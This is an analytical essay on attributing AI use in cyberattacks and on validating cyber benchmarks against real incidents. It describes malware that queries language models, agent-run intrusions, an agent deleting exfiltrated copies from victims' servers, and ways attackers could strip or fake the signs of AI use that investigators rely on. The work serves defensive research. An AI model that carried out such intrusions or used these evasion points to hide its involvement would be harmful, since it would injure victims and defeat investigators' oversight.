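# Attributing AI involvement in cyber incidents, and why its absence leaves cyber benchmarks unvalidated

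## What it would take to check cyber benchmarks against real attacks

An offensive cyber benchmark is a fixed set of hacking tasks used to measure how often an AI model succeeds. In some benchmarks, such as CyberGym, the model has to trigger known flaws in real software. Others, such as Cybench, use capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of text. People who decide whether to release a model or restrict access to it use the scores to forecast how much harm real attackers could do with it. If a new model solves 60% of the tasks and its predecessor solved 40%, they have to judge whether to expect more harm from attackers who use the new one.

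Benchmark scores alone cannot show whether higher-scoring models do more harm in real attacks. Researchers could check by going back over real intrusions, identifying which models, if any, the attackers used, and seeing whether those with higher scores turned up in more harmful attacks. However, investigators seldom learn whether an attacker used AI at all.

### Predictive validity

Psychologists call this property predictive validity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how to test for it. The investigator gives a test, later obtains an independent measure of the outcome of interest (the "criterion") on the same subjects, and computes the correlation between the two. The tester may have no interest in the test behaviour itself. The paper gives the example of an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but does care about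 something the block score might predict.

Educational and psychological testers share a rulebook, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations (AERA, APA and NCME) jointly own. Each has formally approved it as best practice for its members, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. Testers now treat validity as belonging to a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, so the same test can be sound for one purpose and unproven for another. A benchmark may measure well whether a model can solve capture-the-flag puzzles and still be untested as a forecast of harm. Even success on one set of puzzles may not carry over to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) mentions an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a 2025 competition for high-school students and then solved nothing in a professional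 one.

The SAT, an entrance exam for American colleges, is an example of a test that has been checked against real outcomes. Westrick, Marini and colleagues (2019), in *Validity of the SAT for Predicting First-Year Grades and Retention*, matched the scores of 223,858 students at 171 colleges to their first-year grades. Students who scored between 800 and 990 had an average GPA of 2.50, and those who scored 1400 or more averaged 3.51. The correlation between scores and grades was .32 in the raw data. It rose to .51 after the researchers corrected for the fact that grades are only available for students who enrol, a stronger and more uniform group than everyone who sits the exam. Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2024), in *SAT Score Relationships with College GPA*, extended the comparison to the fourth year.

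The College Board owns the SAT and ran these studies, so a sceptic might discount its enthusiasm for the results. But it is clear what the studies compared. The colleges supplied a list of students with their grades, and the College Board looked up each student's score, so no one had to guess who had taken the exam.

For a cyber benchmark, the counterpart of the student is the model, and the counterpart of the grade is the difference that the model makes to harm from real attacks. That difference is the model's uplift:

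*uplift = harm that attackers cause with the model − harm that the same attackers would have caused without it*

The benchmark has predictive validity to the degree that models with higher scores provide more uplift after release. Testing this is difficult even before anyone examines incident data. There are far fewer models than there were students in the SAT research, so any correlation will be imprecise. The scores also have to vary, and the essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* observes that new models quickly reach the ceiling of even the hardest tests. When most recent models get nearly full marks, the scores can no longer distinguish the more dangerous ones, which is a severe version of the restricted range that the SAT researchers had to correct for.

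Even a good benchmark will probably correlate imperfectly with real-world harm. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) divides risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. A benchmark identifies a hazard and covers part of the second step, but it doesn't measure whether attackers will choose to use the model. They are more likely to do so if it cuts their costs, lets them hit many targets at once, requires little skill or helps them evade defences. A weak correlation between scores and harm could therefore mean that the benchmark measures the wrong capability, or that it measures the right one but attackers had no use for it. Detailed information about individual incidents is needed to tell which explanation is correct.

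### The record a check would need

For each intrusion, an ideal record would contain roughly the following.

- Whether the attacker used an AI model at all.
- Which model, and which version of it. Benchmark scores belong to particular versions, so "a chatbot" is no help. The record should also describe the software around the model, since Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that a benchmark tests only one of many possible set-ups and that attackers may build better ones.
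- At which stages of the attack. Investigators commonly describe these with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Lukošiūtė and Swanda mapped their own 100 test questions to it and found 23 that touched on evading defences, 17 on collecting data, and none on gaining initial access or moving from machine to machine inside a network. An attack in which the model helped only with getting in would be no test of that benchmark.
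- How much of the work the model did, as opposed to the attacker and the attacker's ordinary tools.
- What harm followed, in money, stolen data, lost services or injury.
- What would have happened without the model.

Investigators have to establish the first item, whether the attacker used AI, before any of the others. Until they know that, they cannot name the model or say what it did, and they have no reason to ask what would have happened without it. But knowing only that AI was used reveals little about how much it contributed to the harm. If a ransomware gang asks a chatbot to polish the English in its ransom note and then shuts down a hospital with tools it has owned for years, an accurate record would show AI involvement and enormous harm, but the uplift would be close to zero. If someone who cannot program gets a model to write a working data-stealing program and uses it to rob one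 small firm, the attack would cause modest harm, nearly all of it uplift.

The share of the work a model did is a poor guide to uplift for the same reason. A model might do nine-tenths of the work in an operation that a skilled crew would have completed more slowly without it, or it might supply the one step that the attacker could not manage. Nobody observes how the attack would have gone without the model, so the last item on the list is always an estimate. A good estimate draws on what the same attackers did before they had the model, or on what similar attackers manage without one.

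The harm entry will be approximate too. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), which discusses checking selection tests against job performance, warns that any practical measure only approximates the outcome of interest. Ransom payments are easy to count, but they leave out the weeks of disruption and the victims who refused to pay.

Cronbach and Meehl go further and say the criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test. They imagine researchers who check a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's rating, then learn that the psychiatrist called one easy-going patient rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter. An analyst's opinion that an attacker "probably used AI" can be just as weak a criterion if it depends on an equally slight sign.

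Imperfect incident records could still get a check started, since science often starts from rough criteria. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of Binet's intelligence scale, which psychologists first valued because its results tended to match schoolteachers' opinions of their pupils. Psychologists later came to trust the scale over the teachers. Incident records may be a weaker starting point, though, because the teachers knew the children they were judging, while an incident responder may have only a few files and a server log.

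### Degrees of AI involvement

A yes-or-no answer about AI involvement also hides too much, because the term covers any use of a model in preparing or carrying out an intrusion. Dividing that range into five levels helps.

At the lowest level, the model supplies advice or text. The attacker asks a chat assistant a technical question, gets help with a bug, or has it draft a phishing email. One of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's test questions asks whether one can search part of a Linux system's files directly for passwords and access keys, and an administrator might ask the same thing. Such advice may leave nothing on the victim's machines.

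At the next level, a model writes code before the attack. The attacker deploys the finished program, and the model plays no further part. Bengio and colleagues quote a security company's finding that one ransomware group used a data-destroying script "likely" written by a language model. Evidence at this level is typically hedged in this way.

In a third kind of case, the malware itself queries a language model during an attack, as the program LAMEHUG does to obtain new code. Bengio and colleagues judged such malware still experimental in early 2026, partly because it depends on an outside AI service that can suspend the attacker's account.

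In other intrusions, a model generates commands as the attack proceeds. A person chooses the target, breaks the operation into manageable pieces and steps in when something goes wrong, while the model works out the next command. Bengio and colleagues describe this sort of division of labour as the dominant pattern in both research and practice.

At the highest level of AI involvement, an agent (a model that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal) runs most stages of the operation. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions.

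These levels measure how closely a model takes part in an attack, not uplift or harm, and a single intrusion can involve several of them. They matter for validation because benchmarks also test different levels of involvement. Lukošiūtė and Swanda criticize many cyber benchmarks for testing autonomous, multi-step problem solving, when the misuse that AI companies had documented by early 2025 consisted largely of questions and answers in an ordinary chat window. Incidents in which attackers only asked for advice would be a poor check on an agent benchmark, because they don't involve the autonomous work it tests.

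### Which model, and which attacker

In computer security, "attribution" normally means actor attribution, which is working out which person, gang or government was responsible for an intrusion. AI attribution means working out whether the attacker used AI and, if so, how and with which model. Investigators can succeed at one and fail at the other. Police might arrest a thief and never learn that a chatbot wrote the thief's code. An AI company might read every instruction an account gave its model without knowing whose account it is. Even then, the company sees only the part of the attack that passed through its service.

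Benchmark validation depends mainly on AI attribution, but actor attribution helps with the hardest entry in the record, which is whether the attackers could have done the same thing without AI. Investigators who know which group was responsible can compare the attack with that group's earlier work. For the development of attack tools across 2024 and 2025, Bengio and colleagues found it unclear whether AI had enabled substantial attacks beyond the attackers' own level of sophistication, though they thought some people who steal data and passwords would be unlikely to launch their attacks without it.

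### What incident evidence showed by early 2026

Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups actively use AI in their operations, but were uncertain whether this had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. Most of what is known about attackers' adoption of AI comes from incident reports and from threat intelligence, the accounts that security and AI companies compile of the attackers they follow. The report concludes that these sources "rarely allow for confident attribution", because a trend might reflect AI assistance or something unrelated, such as better detection, which also raises the number of recorded attacks.

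Total counts of phishing attacks reveal little about whether attackers use language models. Because these models write fluent emails, Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked for a jump in phishing after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that had offered free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably never the bottleneck, and the Freenom episode supports this. But neither count separates emails written by a model from the rest. Attackers might have ignored the new tools, replaced human writers with models without sending more email, or sent more email while other obstacles held the total down.

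Increases in attacks or stolen data are also hard to interpret as evidence of AI use. Bengio and colleagues cite a 32% increase in identity-based attacks in the first half of 2025, and a 92.7% increase in the volume of data that ten major ransomware families stole. They judge that AI's contribution to the growth in data and password theft was limited and probably secondary to other causes. They judge that AI very likely did contribute to phishing and deepfakes, because several sources report attackers using it and because the work is "clearly within AI capabilities".

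This judgement about phishing is sensible and may well be right, but it cannot serve as outcome data for a benchmark. The benchmark's forecast is that capable models lead to more harm, and the second reason already infers harm from capability. Checking the scores against such judgements would therefore be partly circular.

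## Signs of AI in malware, phishing text and code

Only the attacks themselves can provide evidence of AI use that does not already assume what models can do. Investigators usually start with artefacts, meaning anything the attacker left behind, such as a malicious program on a laptop, a script on a server, or the email that got someone to open an attachment. A few artefacts contain the name of the model the attacker used, but most only look as though a model might have written them, which is hard to check.

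### Malware that calls a model

The best evidence of AI involvement is a program that contacts a language model while it runs. An investigator who takes the program apart may find the address of a model service, an access key that identifies the account being used, and the written instructions (prompts) for the model.

LAMEHUG is a well-documented example. On 10 July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency response team, identified a phishing campaign against government bodies. According to Security Affairs' *LameHug*, the emails carried the malware in a ZIP file disguised as a ministry document. The Hacker News (2025) lists one version under the file name "AI_generator_uncensored_Canvas_PRO_v0.9.exe". Splunk examined a sample's code and found that the program posed as an image generator while a hidden part of it queried a language model for the attacker.

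Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a report by the company's threat intelligence group, includes two of LAMEHUG's prompts. One asks for commands that collect details of the computer, its running programs and its network, and write them to a text file. The other asks for commands that copy Office, PDF and text documents from the user's folders. LAMEHUG sends these prompts to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model from Alibaba Cloud, through Hugging Face, a model-hosting platform. LAMEHUG runs the returned commands without checking them, then sends the results to the attacker's server.

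The malware's code and prompts are enough to record in an incident report that the attacker used AI, which model it was, and that it helped survey the machine and collect files. The attribution to an actor is less certain, because CERT-UA had only moderate confidence in linking the campaign to APT28, a group that Google describes as backed by the Russian government. The uplift from AI was probably small, since a programmer could have written the same commands into the malware directly, and the attackers clearly knew what they wanted from the machine. Fetching the commands at run time may help the malware get past antivirus software that looks for known code, but the file alone doesn't show whether it did.

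Even when malware specifies which model it uses, investigators may not be able to tell the version. Google describes an experimental program, PROMPTFLUX, that uses Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software will not recognise it. The program requests "gemini-1.5-flash-latest", where "latest" means it always gets the most current stable release. An investigator would also need the date of each request to identify the version used.

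Malware can contain a prompt without using a model. Google found that FRUITSHELL, which attackers have used in real operations, contains prompts meant to get it past security systems that rely on language models. Network addresses can also mislead. Researchers at Akamai found a malicious file that contacted an address ending in the path that chat-model services commonly use. They expected it to be generating code with a model, but its requests did not follow the format such a service requires. They describe the address as a command-and-control channel, which an attacker uses to send orders to malware.

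Plenty of harmless software contains access keys for AI services. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes a search through a year of files on VirusTotal, a site where anyone can upload a suspicious file for scanning. The researchers looked for the distinctive formats of AI providers' keys and found over 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless files that had leaked a key, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. The researchers did better when they also searched for prompts and had a language model judge which looked malicious. This led them to MalTerminal, which uses GPT-4 to write either ransomware or a "reverse shell" that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone deployed it. It may have been a demonstration or a tool for authorised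 security testing.

Attackers have a reason to move keys and prompts out of their malware, because a provider can disable the program by revoking an embedded key. PROMPTSPY is an Android backdoor that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and receives taps and swipes to perform. The backdoor's operators can already replace the key remotely, according to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). They could also have the malware contact only their own server, which would query the model. The file on the victim's device would then contain neither a key nor a prompt.

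### PromptLock

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, and named it PromptLock (ESET, 2025). PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model (one whose parameters are public), through Ollama, a program for running models locally. The malware contained prompts for the model to write short scripts that listed the files on the machine, inspected them, sent out selected data and encrypted files. A function for destroying data appeared to be unfinished.

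ESET had found Windows and Linux versions of PromptLock on VirusTotal. It had not seen them in any attack and thought the malware was a proof of concept or a work in progress. On 3 September, ESET added in an update that academics had contacted it about their study *Ransomware 3.0*, whose prototype closely resembled the samples.

New York University's engineering school, NYU Tandon, says in *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* that doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues built PromptLock to show that language models could carry out a complete attack. Confusion arose after the team uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* attributes the confusion to security analysts who mistook the prototype for real malware,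 and adds that it does not work outside the lab.

ESET was right about the AI in PromptLock. It identified the model, how the program reached it and what the generated scripts did, and it maintains that these findings stand. But a file alone cannot show that anyone used it against a victim. The evidence of use for LAMEHUG was emails to Ukrainian officials, whereas for PromptLock there was only an upload to a site open to anyone, including researchers.

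A dataset for checking benchmarks should include LAMEHUG but not PromptLock, a research prototype that was never used in an attack. Lists of AI-enabled malware can easily contain both. Google's 2025 tracker has them in the same table, with PromptLock marked as experimental. *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, notes that the prototype had caused no actual harm. Anyone who counted entries without reading these notes would wrongly count PromptLock as an attack.

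### Files left by coding agents

Some attackers work with a coding agent, a model that writes files and runs commands on its user's computer, rather than building a model into their malware. These agents read instructions from files in the project folder, and some keep notes there between sessions. The files often have standard names that an investigator can search for.

Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google's threat intelligence group found an exposed server hosting Recon, a tool for scouting targets and managing stolen passwords and keys. The server also held instruction and knowledge files named AGENTS.md, KNOWLEDGE.md and agentic_vuln_research.md, a memory folder, and a folder for OpenClaw, an agent program. These files and folders are unlikely to have had an innocent purpose, since they were stored with a credential-theft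 tool.

Such files show that somebody set up an agent for the job, and sometimes what they told it to do, but not how much of the work the agent did. General instruction files work with several products, so they may not identify the model. Investigators can say more when they tie the instructions to a particular campaign. In the second quarter of 2026, Google's incident responders at Mandiant examined an attack in which someone used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. Google's researchers concluded that the instructions let the agent run the scanning, fix problems as they came up and switch between internet addresses without help.

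Files found on a victim's computer may belong to the victim's own developers. QUIETVAULT, a credential stealer in Google's 2025 report, makes this harder to determine because it uses AI tools already installed on the infected machine to search for secrets, so traces of a legitimate tool may also be traces of the attack. Files found on an attacker's server may be somebody else's work. For example, Google saw attackers experimenting with "wooyun-legacy", a public add-on for Claude Code that supplies the model with over 85,000 past vulnerability cases. A copy of it is evidence of interest but doesn't show that an exploit succeeded.

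An attacker can delete the project folder or never move it off their own machine, and victims normally receive only the finished program. Google was lucky to find Recon when it did, because the exposed directory soon became a working dashboard for more than 23,800 stolen secrets.

### Comments, formatting and mistakes

If investigators find no keys, prompts or project files, the only evidence left is the style of the code. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, but it required a valid password.

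Google had "high confidence" that an AI model was involved, based on the structure and content of the exploit script. The script had detailed help menus, a tidy textbook layout, many explanatory notes like those in teaching material, and an invented score on CVSS, a standard scale for rating how severe a flaw is. The score is probably the most telling detail, because criminals have little reason to rate the severity of their own secret exploit.

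Google also concluded that AI had helped to find the flaw. The software's developer had added an exception that contradicted the two-factor rule. Google explains that language models are good at noticing contradictions like this, whereas conventional scanners look for crashes and unsafe handling of data. But people find logical mistakes too, and a criminal who found this one by hand and then asked a chatbot to write the exploit could have produced much the same script.

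Style also does not identify the model. Google did not believe the model was Gemini, but it could have been any other. The harm entry might be empty as well. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with their planned mass attack, and Google thinks its early discovery may have prevented it.

Comments in the code can be more explicit. CANFAIL, malware that Google links to suspected Russian intrusions in Ukraine, contains comments identifying blocks of code that are never used. Google thinks a language model wrote the comments to explain filler that the attacker had requested as camouflage. LONGSTREAM, from the same activity, checks the computer's daylight-saving status 32 times, although its job is to download other malware. These checks are weaker evidence of AI use than CANFAIL's comments, because malware authors padded their programs with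 junk code long before language models could write it. Automatic padding tools don't usually add comments explaining the junk code.

Sublime Security summarises a similar analysis by Microsoft of a phishing campaign from August 2025. Microsoft's Security Copilot, an AI tool, picked out long descriptive function names with random-looking endings and an over-engineered structure as signs of AI. But careful programmers also write descriptive names, and the tools attackers use to disguise code also add random characters. The reliability of the verdict therefore depends on how often Security Copilot mistakes human-written code, including disguised code, for AI-written code.

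Models also make characteristic mistakes, such as calling a function that does not exist in the library they are using. An investigator can find these calls by checking the library's documentation, but a single one proves little, because people also misremember functions or follow instructions for an older version. An attacker who tests the program will soon notice the mistake, because the program will fail at that line. The mistakes that remain are mostly in text that never runs, like the invented CVSS score, or in malware that doesn't work, so they are a poor way to find AI use in successful attacks, which cause most of the harm that benchmarks are supposed to forecast.

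Stylistic traces are easy to remove. Compiling a program into machine code discards the comments and layout. Text that the program needs when it runs, such as a help menu or a prompt, survives, so SentinelOne's researchers could search compiled programs for prompts. An attacker can also ask the model to leave out explanations. LAMEHUG's prompts already end with an instruction to return only commands, because the malware has to run the reply.

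Stylistic evidence is also losing value because legitimate programmers use coding assistants. Attackers borrow a great deal of code, including public libraries, administration scripts and open-source security tools. If the original author used an assistant, the attacker's toolkit may look AI-written even though the attacker has never touched a model. The strength of a stylistic sign depends on a ratio:

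*strength of the sign = share of AI-using attackers whose code shows it ÷ share of other attackers whose code shows it*

If 60% of attackers who use AI have textbook-style comments in their code, and 5% of other attackers do too, finding such comments multiplies the odds of AI use by 12. If assistant-written code spreads until 30% of the other attackers have them, the same finding only doubles the odds. These figures are made up, but it seems fairly safe to expect the comments to become weaker evidence of AI use. Each year there is more assistant-written code to borrow, and human programmers may pick up the style themselves.

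### Statistical detectors and the email study

Statistical detectors replace the analyst's impression with a score. Many text detectors rely on perplexity and burstiness. LevelBlue explains perplexity as how hard it is to predict each word from the words before it, and burstiness as how much the sentences vary in length and structure. AI-generated text tends to score low on both, but so does some human writing, and LevelBlue advises against treating a detector's result as proof.

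The most informative use of such detectors has been on email. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, worked with the security company Barracuda on hundreds of thousands of spam and other malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They could not know for certain who or what had written any one of them. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they assumed that people had written the earlier emails. Any of those that a detector flagged was therefore a mistake:

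*false-positive rate = pre-ChatGPT emails flagged as AI ÷ all pre-ChatGPT emails tested*

The researchers calibrated three detection methods on this older mail and on AI-written emails they generated themselves. All three showed a steady rise in AI-written mail after ChatGPT's release. The most precise method estimated that in April 2025 AI wrote at least 51% of spam and about 14% of business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee for a wire transfer.

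Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the emails flagged as AI-generated were more formal than the rest and had fewer grammatical errors, but conveyed no more urgency. Some were reworded versions of the same message, apparently to test which wording worked best. Barracuda infers that attackers were mainly using AI to polish their emails and had not changed their tactics. The detection method may partly explain the difference in formality, since a detector that looks for smooth, predictable prose will tend to flag formal emails. It is less likely to have affected the comparison of urgency.

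This is much better evidence of AI use than an argument from what models can do. The old mail gave the researchers many emails that were almost certainly not AI-generated, from the same sort of traffic they wanted to measure. But it doesn't show how spammers who avoid AI were writing by 2025, and if their style had changed since 2022, the false-positive rate may have changed too. The AI-written examples came from the researchers, so the detectors could also miss emails that real attackers had edited or produced differently. The result is only a share of messages, which doesn't identify the models used or show whether the polished emails fooled more people.

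Applying the method to intrusions would be much harder. Investigators can read an email as the attacker sent it, but code may reach them compiled, disguised or not at all. Many of the commands in an intrusion are only a few words long and can be written in only a few ways. A toolkit may also mix new code with parts that are ten years old, so the date of an attack doesn't show when each part was written. Barracuda's filters collect emails in bulk, but *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that often only the victim, and perhaps an incident response company, has the evidence from an intrusion.

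Researchers could run a code detector on malware from before coding assistants existed to measure its false-positive rate on old code. To measure that rate on recent code, they would need recent malware known for certain to have been written without AI. They would also need attackers' real AI-written programs, after editing and compiling, to find out how many the detector misses.

Even an accurate detector would settle few individual cases. Suppose it catches 90% of AI-written files and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and that 20 files out of 1,000 are AI-written. It would correctly flag 18 files and wrongly flag 49, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged files would not be AI-written. Researchers can correct for such errors when estimating the overall share of AI-written files, but checking benchmark scores requires knowing whether each attack involved AI. Detectors may also get worse.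 Sublime Security quotes a warning that reliable detection of AI text may become impossible as models' output becomes more like human writing.

### AI-written code and AI-run attacks

Proof that a model wrote the malware would not show that a model ran the attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes three cases from the company Gambit Security that show the difference. In one, the operator of a credential-theft scheme called Zerofot built its scanner with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Between 5 April and 23 May 2026, the operation collected 2,975 working keys and credentials from 1,742 victims' systems. The scanner searched for exposed files, downloaded them and tested the credentials inside, which ordinary programs can do without a model. The thefts are therefore not evidence that AI can carry out an intrusion.

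RAGE, an attack framework that installs cryptocurrency miners on other people's servers, has code that appears to be AI-generated, and it also contacts a DeepSeek model while in use. The model advises the operator on running the network of miners, while the framework has its own modules for scanning and exploitation. An investigator who found both signs of AI might wrongly conclude that the model was breaking into the servers. An investigator has to work out what the program does with the model's reply before deciding which part of the attack to attribute to the model.

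In the third case, a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code inside six organisations in late June 2026, and the model generated and executed commands during the attack. Some of the AI-assisted activity left revealing descriptions and labels on the victims' systems, but an agent can also remove traces of its activity. At one organisation, Claude made compressed copies of two databases at the operator's request, transferred one copy to the operator's machine and then deleted that copy from the victim's server.

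## Signs of AI in how an intrusion unfolds

When a model directs an attack as it happens, its behaviour may show up in the victim's logs even if investigators recover no files. Logs are the records that computers and networks keep of logins, commands and requests, usually with the time of each. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives inhumanly fast operation as one behavioural sign of AI.

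Logs can reveal a model only if it took part in the attack itself, not if it just gave advice or wrote a program beforehand. Even when an agent ran the attack, investigators have to rule out both a person typing commands and an ordinary script, which follows steps its author fixed in advance. Ruling out the person is usually much easier.

### Speed and parallel sessions

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, timed hacking agents they had built on GPT-4o. The agents typically responded within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds to read, think and type. They also timed the bots attacking their decoy servers on the open internet, and most of those responded in under 1.7 seconds too. A fast response is therefore good evidence that no person is typing the commands, but almost no evidence that the attacker is using a model rather than a script.

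Agents can also be slower than scripts, because the model has to generate each step. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) includes part of the log of an agent, running on the model Kimi K3, that attacked a decoy server. The server demanded short written explanations, and the agent took three to nine seconds to write each one. An investigator who looked only for superhuman speed could have missed this agent.

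Parallel sessions have the same weakness. Port scanners and password-guessing bots opened many connections at once long before language models existed. Some agents never open parallel sessions, because that depends on the harness, the software that passes the model's requests to its tools. Pasquini and colleagues found that some harnesses carry out several requests at the same time and others one by one.

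### Reactions to unexpected errors

Scripts can handle only the errors their authors anticipated. If a server returns any other error, a script will typically stop, repeat the same request or move on to its next step. A model can read the error message and try a sensible response.

The decoys in *Say Shibboleth* provide clean examples because the researchers invented the rules that the agents ran into. One agent, running on Mistral Medium 3.5, opened a connection with an empty request. The server rejected it and listed the missing fields, and two seconds later the agent resent the request with those fields filled in. When one of the Kimi agent's explanations was rejected for being too short, the agent took about five seconds to send a longer version with two new sentences.

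People can also adapt to strange errors, but they usually can't write two sensible sentences in five seconds. So the most useful sign is probably a reply that fits an unforeseen error and arrives faster than a person could have produced it. This test would miss someone who pastes each error into a chat assistant and copies out the answer, because they would adapt just as well but at human speed.

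Agents don't adapt all the time, either. When the Kimi agent moved to a second target, it resent its earlier explanations with only the site's name changed, much as a script would. A capable agent may also write its own script for repetitive work, in which case most of the log will be scripted traffic even though a model ran the operation. Investigators would have to look for the few moments when something went wrong.

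### Repeated checks and invented credentials

Agents sometimes request information they already have. Pasquini and colleagues explain that some harnesses delete old results once the model's working text gets too long, so the model has to fetch them again. A script would normally have stored them. But monitoring programs also request the same page repeatedly, as do people who have bad connections or forget what they read. Agents may also go back to confirm that a stolen password works, but Pasquini and colleagues' experiments are weak evidence of how often they would do this unprompted, because three of the seven tasks told the agent to confirm its results.

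Attempts to use credentials or accounts that never existed are more distinctive, because language models tend to fill a required field with something plausible when they lack the real value. Pasquini and colleagues used decoys to ask agents which model they were running on. Of 16,925 answers, 7,854 named something else, often a model its developer had already retired.

Harnesses can cause a similar mistake. One called Hermes Agent hides secrets from the model by showing only the first six and last four characters of a key, with dots in between. If the model tries to log in with what it saw, the server receives a key with dots in the middle. A script would have passed on the whole key. A person might copy a shortened key from a screen, but would probably notice the dots.

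Invented details were part of the evidence of AI use in a cloud intrusion that Brucato and Clark (2026) reported for the security company Sysdig in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*. The attacker tried to use Amazon cloud accounts that did not exist, including one numbered 123456789012, according to Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*. Techlomedia's *Hackers Used AI to Take Over an AWS Account* (2026) adds that the attacker referred to a GitHub repository that did not exist and named a session "claude-session".

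Each of these signs could have arisen without AI. The account number looks like a placeholder left in from a copied example, and the repository might have existed once. Attackers can call a session whatever they like, and *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that they could fake behavioural signs. Still, it would be quite a coincidence for all of these signs to appear in one attack, and Sysdig also thought the code looked AI-written, so it seems likely that a model was involved. It is much less clear whether the model chose commands during those eight minutes or wrote a script beforehand, and the label "AI-assisted" covers both.

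### How far a signal should move a belief

Suppose, purely as a hypothetical, that agents run 20% of intrusions. Some pattern in the logs, such as fast and sensible recovery from strange errors, appears in 60% of those intrusions and in 15% of the rest. Out of 1,000 intrusions, agents run 200, and 120 of these show the pattern. Of the other 800, 120 show it as well. An investigator who sees the pattern should therefore raise the probability that an agent ran the intrusion from 20% to 50%:

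*probability of an agent, given the pattern = (0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.12 ÷ 0.24 = 50%*

The probability depends heavily on the share of intrusions that agents are assumed to run. If agents ran only 2% of intrusions, the same pattern would raise the probability to less than 8%. The absence of the pattern is weaker evidence, because many agent-run intrusions don't show it. If agents ran 20% of intrusions, its absence would lower the probability to about 11%.

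An investigator can multiply signals together only if they are independent. A second, independent pattern as strong as the first would raise the investigator's estimate from 50% to 80%. Speed and parallel sessions are clearly not independent, since a single fast scanning script produces both, so counting them separately would make the investigator far too confident.

Nobody appears to have measured the 60% or the 15% for any of these signals on a representative sample of intrusions. The closest research mostly assumes that an agent is present. *Say Shibboleth* describes an earlier system, Trace, which named the right model family in 98% of sessions from the commands alone, but it chose among only seven models in a single practice scenario. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) describes how a website could identify the model behind a browsing agent, assuming the site's operator has already established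 that the visitor is an automated agent. Being able to tell one agent from another doesn't show how often a script or a person would look like an agent.

Researchers could roughly estimate the 15% from logs that predate hacking agents, just as the Barracuda email study used mail from before ChatGPT, but scripts have changed since those logs were recorded. The starting figure of 20% is even harder to estimate, because investigators are still trying to find out what share of intrusions agents run.

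### The Hugging Face intrusion

An agent-run intrusion into Hugging Face, the platform through which LAMEHUG reached its language model, lasted from about 11 to 13 July 2026. It is one of the few cases where outsiders can follow how both the victim and the model's developer worked out what had happened.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system" that had carried it out from start to finish. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and thought the agent's software was built on a harness for security research. But it did not know which model the agent used, or even whether it was a hosted model whose safeguards the attacker had bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards.

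Hugging Face did not explain how it had ruled out a script. Its disclosure emphasises the thousands of actions and the swarm of short-lived computing environments they came from, but these are signs of automation in general. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told SC Media to imagine a burglar who tries a thousand door handles at once, but that description also fits a password-guessing botnet. The apparent harness is better evidence, because a harness has little purpose without a model to run in it.

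Hugging Face also had an unusually good log, whereas most victims have only the records of their own machines. Its later reconstruction, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including the preparations before the attacker got into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators recovered these actions from the agent's own logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. The total is so close to the one from 16 July that Hugging Face was probably already working from much of the same material then.

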